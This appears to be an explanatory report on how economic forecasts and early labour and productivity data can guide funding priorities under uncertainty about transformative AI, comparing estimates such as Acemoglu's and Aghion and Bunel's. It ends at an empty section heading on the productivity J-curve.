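# How economic evidence and modelling can inform prioritisation under uncertainty about transformative AI

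## Priorities, uncertainty and the economic terms needed

Prioritisation means deciding which problems and programmes get limited money, people and attention. Governments and foundations now have to do this for artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone knows how large its effects will be. Money spent on AI cannot also be spent on pandemics or poverty, and the forecasts that might guide the split vary enormously. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares nine estimates, in which AI adds anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over a decade. If an economy would grow 2 percent a year without AI, the lowest estimate would leave it about 23 percent larger after ten years, and the highest would make it sixteen times as large. The range somewhat overstates the disagreement, because some of the high figures are for scenarios in which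 AI can do nearly all human work, which the forecasters do not necessarily expect.

Governments have to set budgets before the debate over AI's economic effects is settled. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), whose projections Congress works from, allows for a boost to productivity from AI of just 0.1 percentage points between 2026 and 2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. In the same round of projections, federal debt rises from 101 to 120 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) by 2036 (CBO, 2026). Much faster growth would change that ratio considerably. A government that borrows against an AI boom that never comes risks a debt crisis, as AI Frontiers points out, and one that plans for modest growth may face mass job losses with an unemployment system that was not designed for them.

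### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition goes back to a 2016 piece Holden Karnofsky wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, point out that it defines the technology by its results. The term "artificial general intelligence" instead describes what a system can do, which is any intellectual task a human can. A narrower system might therefore be transformative, while a general intelligence that nobody deploys would not be.

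"About as much" has proved hard to quantify. One threshold in the 2024 draft is output growth of at least 30 percent a year, which is roughly ten times the average of the industrial age and would double an economy in under three years. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, instead use total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports their definition, AI is transformative if it raises TFP growth to at least three to five times the historical average. If TFP normally grows 1 percent a year, a round figure for a rich country, the threshold is 3 to 5 percent. An economy could meet that threshold without coming near 30 percent output growth. Two forecasters who both give transformative AI a one-in-five chance may therefore mean very different events.

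Other definitions use no number. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reserve the term for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, defines it by practically irreversible change across all of society, which AI could cause without any jump in growth. Counting automated tasks works less well than it sounds. The investor Vinod Khosla proposed a threshold of 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs, but machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did for work in 1800, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe, and people found other tasks.

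### Capability, economic effect and what lasts

Arguments about AI's importance often conflate what AI can do, how that affects the economy, and which effects last, though each needs its own evidence.

A capable AI system may have little economic effect for a long time. According to AI Frontiers, AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, yet a hospital that wants to rely on it has to deal with device regulation, malpractice liability and insurance codes. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) find the same gap across the whole economy, where measured use of AI has grown fast but its effects on the labour market have stayed fairly muted. In their view, this is equally consistent with AI's effects remaining modest and with the economy being at the very start of something extreme.

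Large economic effects differ in how long they last, which economists call their persistence. Unemployment can jump and then fall back as people find other work, whereas a change in who controls an army could last beyond the lifetimes of everyone involved.

AI can also have lasting effects without first raising measured economic growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth speeds up only after machines take over the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back, which delays the large gains. The dangers could come sooner, because an AI that outclassed humans only at software engineering could still help a malicious user hack the financial system or a virology lab. If Jones is right, a forecast of slow growth is much weaker reassurance about safety than it appears.

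"Long-run outcomes" include at least survival, wealth and who holds power. Risks to survival, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, are called existential risks. Power is included because ownership matters more as labour matters less. In the models that Trammell and Korinek review, labour's share of income falls towards zero once machines can replace workers throughout production, even in cases where wages rise. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, warns that growing inequality could erode democracy, which could then deepen the inequality. A funder can learn something about future wealth from a GDP forecast, but almost nothing about survival or power without much further argument.

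### The value of information

Funders usually lack solid evidence about new technologies, so they rely on forecasts and models instead. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if somebody answers a question first. It is zero if no possible answer would change the decision.

In a hypothetical case, a foundation can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A yields 10 units of benefit if AI proves transformative and 1 if it does not, while Programme B yields 4 either way. If p is the probability that AI proves transformative, A's expected benefit is 10p + (1 − p), or 1 + 9p, which exceeds 4 only when p is above one third. A foundation that puts p at 30 percent expects 3.7 units from A, so it picks B.

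If it could learn whether transformation is coming before spending anything, it would switch to A and get 10 in the 30% of cases where the answer is yes, and stay with B and get 4 in the other 70%. Its expected yield would rise from 4 to 5.8, so a perfect answer is worth 1.8.

Real studies are never that good. If a study can move the probability only between 25 and 32 percent, it is worth nothing to this decision, however good its economics, because even at 32 percent A's expected yield is 3.88, less than B's 4, and the foundation still chooses B. A more informative study might have a one-in-three chance of raising the probability to 50 percent and otherwise lower it to 20. At 50 percent A yields 5.5, a gain of 1.5 over B, so the study is worth 0.5 before it is run. Forecasting researchers have begun to measure this value for actual questions about AI.

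The yields determine the threshold of one third, so estimating them can be more useful than refining the probability. If A yielded 100 under transformative AI, it would be the better choice at any probability above about 3 percent. Further work on whether the probability is 25 or 32 percent would again be pointless, because A would be better either way.

Actual funders have more options than A or B. The *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) of Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute notes that large funders usually spread their money, partly because returns diminish and partly because funding something new teaches them about it. They can also postpone an irreversible choice to keep their options open, though this leaves the choice to later people who may hold different values. Where policy can adjust step by step, short-range forecasts may be more useful than long-range ones. Korinek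 recommends looking for strategies that do reasonably well across several scenarios. Programme B is one such strategy, but the foundation forgoes 6 units by choosing it if transformation comes.

### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-time rise in output, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in its growth rate. Over a few years the two can be almost impossible to tell apart.

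Suppose an economy grows 2 percent a year without AI. In one future, AI makes it 10 percent more productive over a decade, after which growth returns to 2 percent. In another, AI raises growth to 3 percent permanently. After ten years, both economies are about 10 percent larger than they would have been without AI. After fifty years, the first is still 10 percent larger, while the second is 63 percent larger. A decade of growth figures would not be enough to tell which future had arrived, so economists also need evidence about the mechanism by which AI raises growth.

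Some historical evidence supports expecting a level effect. According to AI Frontiers, electricity and computers raised living standards, and then growth settled down again. The article says the same of the Industrial Revolution, but this is hard to accept because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, global growth clearly accelerated then. They add that steady exponential growth is a recent anomaly.

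In most growth theory, long-run growth comes from new ideas, so a lasting growth effect would probably have to come through research. But in the model that Korinek and colleagues use, a one-time increase in research input raises the stock of ideas in the long run without changing its long-run growth rate. Faster growth would last only if research input kept growing faster, which is conceivable if AI systems do the research and their number rises with the supply of computing power.

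Machines that build machines are another route to rapid growth. Trammell and Korinek consider the extreme case in which capital can replace labour perfectly, so output is the sum of what machines and workers produce. Growth then depends mainly on how many machines one machine can build in a year. If that number stays constant, output grows exponentially, and rapidly unless the number is very low or people save almost nothing. If the number rises, growth accelerates; for example, the stock of machines might double in one year and triple in the next. "Explosive growth" sometimes means this acceleration and sometimes means growth far above the historical rate, often 30 percent a year.

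### Elasticity of substitution

Whether anything like that happens depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two things buyers use, divided by the percentage change in their relative price. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the price of coding relative to nursing raises the ratio of coding to nursing by only about 5 percent, so coding's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper. When the elasticity is below one, the scarce task is a bottleneck, meaning that it holds back output.

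Suppose half of all tasks, measured by spending, become free, and the workers who used to do them move to the other half. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle factory needs two wheels for every frame. Twice as many workers now do the remaining tasks, so output doubles but can't rise further. At an elasticity of 0.5, the free tasks can partly replace the scarce ones, and output rises at most fourfold. As the elasticity approaches one, the possible gain grows without limit.

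These figures follow from the price formula in the model of Korinek and colleagues. The formula raises each task's cost, measured in units of final output, to the power 1 − σ, where σ is the elasticity, and weights it by the task's original share of spending. The weighted costs must sum to one. If half the tasks cost nothing, then 0.5 × c^(1 − σ) = 1, so c = 2^(1/(1 − σ)), where c is the cost of the remaining tasks relative to their original cost. Labour is then the only paid input, so wages and output also rise by a factor of c. In other cases, the 2 becomes one divided by the share of tasks that still need people.

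| Elasticity across tasks | Output if half of tasks become free | Output if nine-tenths become free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 16 times | 10,000 times |

The calculation gives a high estimate of output because it assumes workers can change jobs at no cost. If workers who lost their tasks found no other work, output would only double with an elasticity of 0.5 and would not rise at all with an elasticity of zero.

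Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5, which traces to a 2019 estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that other estimates range from below one to above one. This is thin support for a value that determines whether the gain is fourfold or unlimited. Jones and Tonetti also assume an elasticity below one and fit their model to US history. They find that automation speeds up growth so gradually that output in 2040 is only 4 percent higher than it would have been without the acceleration.

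The elasticity also affects who gets rich. In the example, people remain the bottleneck, and their wages rise as much as output. Trammell and Korinek use a broader elasticity, between capital and labour as a whole, and put it at no more than one today. If AI pushed it above one, a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth, and the owners of machines would receive an ever larger share of income.

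### How economists came to the subject

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main US network for academic economists, held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017. The resulting book, published in 2019, dealt mostly with narrow systems that did one task well. Economists took up broader questions a few years later.

The Global Priorities Institute's 2024 agenda starts from the need to prioritise scarce resources. It treats AI as one important issue among several and favours questions that matter for decisions and that few researchers have studied. These include whether bottlenecks will prevent explosive growth, how long the damage from a catastrophe lasts, and how much society should pay to make one less likely. Protection against global catastrophe benefits future generations as well as the present one, so markets and governments probably supply too little of it.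 Yet the small economic literature on catastrophes was almost all about climate change.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2025 agenda starts from transformative AI itself and sets out nine "Grand Challenges": economic growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics (the use of economic strength for geopolitical ends), information flows, safety risks, human well-being, and the transition to the new economy. Its questions range from how to spot the early signs of a growth explosion to what economics can contribute to understanding meaning in a world without work.

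In September 2025 the same three economists brought colleagues to Stanford for another NBER conference. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that they asked contributors to assume that transformative AI exists and to work out what follows in their own fields. For the foundation's choice above, the sixteen resulting papers are relevant to what the programmes would yield but do not address how likely transformation is.

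By July 2026 the subject had reached the mainstream. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, called for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories within days. The laureates included Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest published.

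## The productivity formula: Acemoglu against Aghion and Bunel

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) and *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) use the same formula, but the second paper's forecast is ten times as high. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel expect AI to add 0.68 percentage points every year, or 6.8 percent over the decade.

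### Why the formula works for small changes

The formula multiplies two numbers:

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on profitably × average cost saving on those tasks

This is a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result that relates savings in one part of an economy to the gain for the whole. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 5 percent of all costs and software makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.5 percent fewer resources. Firms will also use more of the cheaper bookkeeping in place of other things, but this adds very little, because the price has barely moved and they would already have made any swap that was worth much at the old price.

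So for small changes, the formula doesn't require the elasticity of substitution, but it assumes that markets work well enough for spending on a task to reflect what the task is worth.

### Acemoglu's inputs

Acemoglu splits the two numbers into four. He starts with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of how much of each task AI could perform. He weights occupations by their share of US wages and finds that 20 percent of labour tasks are "exposed", meaning that AI could do most of the work. A study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision (software that interprets images) found AI cheaper than people for only 23 percent of exposed tasks. Acemoglu applies that figure to AI in general, which leaves 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks worth handing to AI.

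For the saving on each task, he averages two experiments. One found a 40 percent gain in professional writing with ChatGPT, and the other a 14 percent gain in customer service, so the average is 27 percent. This is a saving on labour only. Wages are a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, and the total cost therefore falls by about 14.4 percent. The whole calculation is:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years

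Output would rise somewhat more than productivity, because firms would also invest more. Acemoglu puts the rise in GDP at 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the decade, or up to about 1.56 percent if investment responds as it did to earlier automation. He does not count the additional investment as a gain in welfare, because people consume less to fund it.

### Changing one input at a time

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online resource updated in November 2026, compares the two papers' inputs. The last column below shows Acemoglu's calculation with a single input changed to Aghion and Bunel's value.

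| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year TFP gain if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 1.99% |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.44% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.98% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.71% |
| All four together | | | 10.3 | 6.84% |

Exposure contributes most to the higher result, accounting for 47 percent of the gap when measured in logarithms, which suit inputs that are multiplied together. Profitability accounts for another 33 percent. The size of the saving, which most experiments with AI at work try to measure, accounts for only 17 percent.

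Exposure is also where the two papers are hardest to compare. Aghion and Bunel take their 60 percent from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that rates the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. They acknowledge that the study does not give a share of GDP, but assume that the share would be similar. Another study they cite, which does rate tasks, found 18.5 percent, close to Acemoglu's figure. A good part of the tenfold gap may therefore come from a different definition of exposure rather than a different view of AI.

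Aghion and Bunel's case on profitability is stronger. The 23 percent profitable share reflects what computer vision cost at the time of the study, and a ten-year forecast that keeps it assumes AI will get no cheaper. If computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year, the share reaches about 50 percent within ten years, and if they fall by 50 percent a year, about 80 percent. Acemoglu does consider cheaper chips, but finds the total stays around 0.9 percent.

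The savings estimates differ because they count different experiments. Acemoglu excludes from his main estimate a trial in which programmers worked 56 percent faster, because he doubts that the gain applies broadly. Aghion and Bunel include it, and for customer service they use the gain of about 25 percent that workers reached after a few months, instead of 14 percent. With the lowest and highest values they consider plausible for every input, the formula gives a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

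Aghion and Bunel also estimate AI's effect without the formula. If AI matches the electricity boom in 1920s Europe, annual productivity growth rises by 1.3 percentage points, and if it matches the American computer boom around 2000, by 0.8 points. These figures are for labour productivity, or output per unit of labour, so they cannot be strictly compared with the estimate of 0.68. The method also assumes that AI is comparable to electricity and computers, which is much of what they are trying to forecast.

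### Other estimates on the same scale

The table below covers TFP only. Where a source gives an annual rate, the total is ten times that rate, ignoring compounding.

| Estimate | Percentage points a year | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.66% |
| Penn Wharton, to 2035 | about 0.15 on average | 1.5% |
| OECD economists, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 | 2.5% to 6% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 6.8% |
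| OECD economists, 2026 | up to 0.9 | up to 9% |

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the same formula and adds a schedule for how fast firms adopt AI (Arnon 2025, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*). It projects that AI's contribution to annual productivity growth will rise from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of about 0.2 points in 2032, then fade as firms run out of tasks to hand over. Almost all of the effect is on the level of productivity, which is 3.7 percent higher by 2075, and the lasting boost to growth is less than 0.04 points a year.

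Arnon starts from the same task ratings as Acemoglu but finds 40 percent of GDP exposed. The original ratings sort tasks into bands, one of which covers tasks where AI could do 50 to 90 percent of the work and carries a score of 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu excluded this band because he read the score as meaning that AI could do exactly half the work. Arnon includes it and gives it a weight of 70 percent. Together with a higher weight for the next band up, this doubles the most influential input in the formula without any new evidence about AI.

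Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), economists at the OECD, apply the approach sector by sector in *Miracle or Myth?*. They add the benefit to each industry when its suppliers become cheaper. They subtract a "Baumol effect", in which industries that AI barely improves take up a growing share of the economy and hold back average productivity growth. They find that the total gain depends mainly on how fast firms adopt AI and how many kinds of activity it helps. These factors closely match the two inputs on which Aghion and Bunel differ from Acemoglu.

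The same economists have since raised the top of their projected range to 0.9 points a year for the United States, in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026). They find that the Baumol effect stays small if buyers switch easily between industries' products, or if workers and capital can move freely. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher OECD figure of 1.3 points, but for labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment.

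### Old experiments and hard tasks

The experiments behind the 2024 papers date from 2023 and tested models that are now several generations old. But newer evidence on savings changes little. In a supplemental appendix, Filippucci, Gal and Schief review seven studies with an average gain of 37 percent. Replacing Acemoglu's 27 percent with that figure raises his ten-year total only from 0.66 to 0.91 percent. Even if AI did the affected work for nothing, a saving of 100 percent, the total would be just 2.5 percent, because he assumes AI will take over so few tasks.

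Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, reaches a much higher estimate of 0.7 to 1.2 points a year. Adhikari keeps exposure at 18 to 20 percent of wages but uses data on how people use Anthropic's models, which suggest that AI makes tasks 9 to 12 times faster. Adhikari attributes the gap with Acemoglu to this speedup, but even a saving of 100 percent yields only 0.25 points a year in Acemoglu's arithmetic. Something else must differ as well, perhaps the share of tasks handed over or the treatment of very large gains. People also presumably give AI the tasks where it helps most, so the speedup may be smaller on other tasks.

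Acemoglu thinks the early experiments are too favourable to AI because they tested what he calls easy-to-learn tasks, where success is simple to measure and does not depend much on context. In hard-to-learn tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, many circumstances matter and there may be no clear measure of success, so an AI has to learn largely by copying what people do. He estimates that at most 73 percent of exposed tasks are easy, and assumes that AI's gains on the hard ones are a quarter as large. This reduces the average gain to about 80 percent of the original figure (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25), and the ten-year productivity gain falls from 0.66 to 0.53 percent. He calls these assumptions speculative.

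According to AI Frontiers, Korinek rejects the division between easy and hard tasks. He sees difficulty as a continuum that AI will move up as developers add computing power and data. AI's success in medical licensing and bar exams gives his view limited support, because exams have answer keys, which most hard tasks lack.

The forecast depends mainly on whether AI can learn hard tasks that Acemoglu does not count as exposed. The dispute over the tasks he does count changes the forecast by only 0.13 percent of output over a decade. If AI could also do much of the nursing, teaching and management that he leaves out, exposure might double or triple, and so might the forecast.

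In May 2026 Digital Today reported that Acemoglu's view had not changed much in two years, partly because studies had yet to show a clear effect of AI on employment or layoffs. The productivity data are also consistent with his estimate. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that the aggregate effect appears small so far. In October, however, he described AI as "potentially very important and transformative" in a post reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). This is compatible with his estimate because his calculation leaves out much of what could make AI important.

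### New tasks, research and large changes

Acemoglu's main estimate leaves out new tasks, meaning work nobody could do before, partly because he sees little sign that AI developers are aiming for them. He accepts that new tasks could raise productivity considerably more than automation does, and in June 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that they are what would make a real difference. Some would also be harmful, such as producing deepfakes or manipulative advertising. In a very speculative example based on research into social media, he shows how AI could appear to raise GDP by 2 percent while making people 0.72 percent worse off.

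The formula also leaves out AI's effect on research. Acemoglu considers large scientific advances from AI unlikely within ten years. The economist Tyler Cowen objects, in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), that if many of the gains come in years ten to fifteen, Acemoglu's paper is misleading even if its wording is defensible. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, and say their estimate is a lower bound in this respect. They expect automating production to raise the level of productivity, and say faster production of ideas could also raise its growth rate.

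Large changes raise a different problem because the arithmetic itself eventually fails, though it stays accurate for surprisingly large gains. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues built on the same approach, simple multiplication gives a gain of 14.4 percent and their full model gives 13.4 percent, according to the MIT Stone Center. But if half of all tasks become free in an economy where labour is the only cost, the formula gives a gain of 50 percent, whereas output at least doubles in the earlier worked example. How much further output rises depends on the elasticity, which the formula does not include.

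### What a priority-setter can learn from it

Whether Acemoglu or Aghion and Bunel are closer to the truth matters to a finance ministry, because a 6 percent difference in productivity after ten years would noticeably change tax revenue. Even with the modest Penn Wharton projection, Arnon reports a very preliminary estimate that AI could reduce US federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. A ministry that wanted a better forecast would probably gain more from funding research on which tasks firms can profitably hand over to AI than from another experiment on how much time AI saves, since that input explains little of the gap.

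The foundation choosing between Programmes A and B needs to know how likely transformative AI is, and the formula is almost no help with that. Suppose AI could profitably do every task in the economy at no cost. With Acemoglu's labour share, the formula would give a productivity gain of 53.5 percent over ten years, or about 4.4 percent a year. That would fall within the range of 3 to 5 percent that Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition implies for a rich country, but far below growth of 30 percent a year. Other growth models produce explosive growth when machines do all human work for free, as they would here. A low result from the formula is not evidence against explosive growth, because the formula cannot produce a high result with any inputs.

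Some economists who doubt that explosive growth is near still expect AI to raise growth by far more than the formula implies. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, but consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline. If the economy would otherwise grow 2 percent a year, AI would add 2 to 3 percentage points annually, at least twice the highest estimate in the table above, although part of that could come from investment rather than TFP. A funder who took Acemoglu's figure as the sceptics' consensus would plan for much less change than many sceptics of explosive growth expect.

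## The first data on jobs and productivity

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by late 2026 economists had four years of data to check the forecasts against. The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young workers, but economists disagree about whether AI caused it.

### Young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time US employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI, using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other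 three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

The first version of the study, from August 2025, put the relative fall at 13 percent. Part of the increase since then is because the estimate no longer adjusts for shocks to individual firms. Under the new method, the relative fall was already 15 percent in July 2025.

Several details suggest that AI is a cause. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the falls are largest in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them with the work. The pattern also remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded. Some economists blame the 2022 rise in interest rates, partly because job postings in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT came out. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each occupation's sensitivity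 to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations stays at 18 percentage points.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap from 18 points to 9. The lower estimate is better if the pandemic left recent graduates less skilled. But if AI replaces the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the higher estimate is better. The pandemic also gave exposed occupations a temporary boom. Their relative position has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020, but 13 of those points only reverse that boom.

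ADP's records also overrepresent large firms and exposed jobs compared with the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in those records but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap is very similar in both sources for professional, information and financial services, and differs mainly for education, health and public administration. The 19 percent is therefore not a national figure, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present it as a causal estimate.

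### The same fall in Denmark

ADP's records are anonymous, so nobody can check whether the firms that stopped hiring young people use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard could check this in Denmark for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

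Early-career employment had fallen in several of these occupations, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not reduce their share of young workers more than other workplaces did. The estimates rule out an effect larger than a third of a percentage point. About 43 percent of workplaces encourage chatbot use, so adoption could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of an overall fall of about 0.6 points, or less than a quarter.

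This comparison would miss an effect that reached both kinds of workplace. For example, a firm that expects AI to do junior work soon might stop hiring juniors before it adopts any AI. Workers also use AI without their employers' support. About 40 percent have used a chatbot at work even where employers offer no encouragement, tools or training. Humlum and Vestergaard judge such spillovers to be small, partly because almost no non-users report any effect on their earnings.

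The Danish records also stop in December 2024. In ADP's data, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations has since grown from about 13 points to about 20. Researchers at the Dallas Fed, the US central bank's branch in Texas, find that the more exposed of the state's existing firms had cut job postings by 5 to 6 percent by mid-2024 and by 8 to 9 percent by early 2026. They also measure exposure rather than use. The Danish study is the better evidence on what chatbots did to junior hiring up to 2024, but it can't show what has happened since.

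### Employment and pay as a whole

Total employment shows much less sign of an effect from AI. In *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, published by Brookings, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab examined how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They found that the share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI barely moved, and that unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from such jobs. The mix has changed slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers or the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release.

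Gimbel and colleagues say their method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one. The fall in employment among young workers is small relative to the whole workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. A 19 percent shortfall in jobs for young workers in those occupations amounts to at most about 1 percent of all jobs. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also find a link between exposure and job losses only for the young, and infer a slight effect on total unemployment. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed.

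In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis finds that employment in the tenth of US industries most exposed to AI fell 1 percent after late 2022, while total employment grew about 2.5 percent. Yet average weekly pay in those industries rose 8.5 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. If AI were only replacing workers, both employment and pay should fall.

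Davis's explanation is that AI replaces textbook knowledge but makes practical experience more valuable. Among occupations where experienced workers earn no more than beginners, wages have grown more slowly in those more exposed to AI. Wages have probably grown slightly faster with greater exposure in occupations where experience pays very well, such as law. Both effects are under 0.3 percentage points a year for a typical difference in exposure. Part of the pattern may also be arithmetic, since average pay rises when firms hire fewer beginners.

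### Productivity growth and AI's share of it

US labour productivity grew 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, and 2.3 percent is barely above the 2.2 percent average since 1947, so the 0.8-point increase may not be the boost that Aghion and Bunel forecast, even though it is similar in size.

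Firms have been buying a lot of equipment, which may account for part of this growth. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if using it makes no one more productive.

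TFP, which adjusts for the extra equipment, has grown only modestly. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, conclude that neither measure yet gives strong evidence of a new era. They are cautiously optimistic because the signals were similarly mixed in the early 1990s, before a long surge in productivity growth.

Comparing industries tests AI's role more directly. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that AI use explains little of the overall acceleration. A few industries account for most of the gains, while industries that make up roughly 64 percent of the economy contributed nothing on balance (full bulletin, Kansas City Fed, 2026). This may be because AI has yet to spread, or because something other than AI raised productivity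 in a few industries.

An effect as small as the one Acemoglu predicts would not be detectable in these statistics. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of growth over the same year. In December, the bureau revised that estimate to 2.4 percent, a change of 0.3 percentage points, which is more than four times what Acemoglu expects AI to contribute annually.

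### Firm surveys and workplace trials

Many firms use AI, but few report large effects. *Firm Data on AI*, a 2026 NBER paper by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, draws on a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 6,000 executives took part, according to the blog post *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026). Humlum and Vestergaard summarise the results as widespread adoption with little perceived effect on employment or productivity. Businesses in and around Missouri were somewhat more positive in a Federal Reserve survey. According to TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?*, these firms see gains in efficiency and output, though nearly half expect no noticeable effect on staffing over the next year.

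Estimates of adoption depend heavily on who is surveyed. In a 2026 research review, Brookings cites Census Bureau data in which fewer than one-fifth of US firms use AI, whereas most Danish employers in exposed occupations have introduced chatbots. Brookings also warns that executives have reasons to exaggerate AI's role, since blaming layoffs on AI is more flattering than admitting they hired too many people. Their reports that AI has had little effect are therefore more credible.

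Studies of particular teams and firms find larger gains. Most studies in the Brookings review report benefits, mainly in coding and customer service. In a 2025 field experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI also improved teamwork across departments. But consultants did worse when they relied on AI for tasks beyond its abilities, and in a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, AI made experienced software developers slower. That trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

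Large gains on particular tasks can still produce only small gains overall. In the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided company chatbots and offered training, 28 percent of workers used chatbots daily and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Across all workplaces, 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some of this new work was checking the AI's output.

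If a tenth of an economy's workers save one hour in eight and spend it on equally valuable work, output rises by 1.25 percent, almost twice Acemoglu's TFP forecast for a decade. Spread over four years, however, that gain is about 0.3 percentage points a year, no more than the revision to the latest productivity figure. The trials and the national statistics are therefore compatible.

### The productivity J-curve

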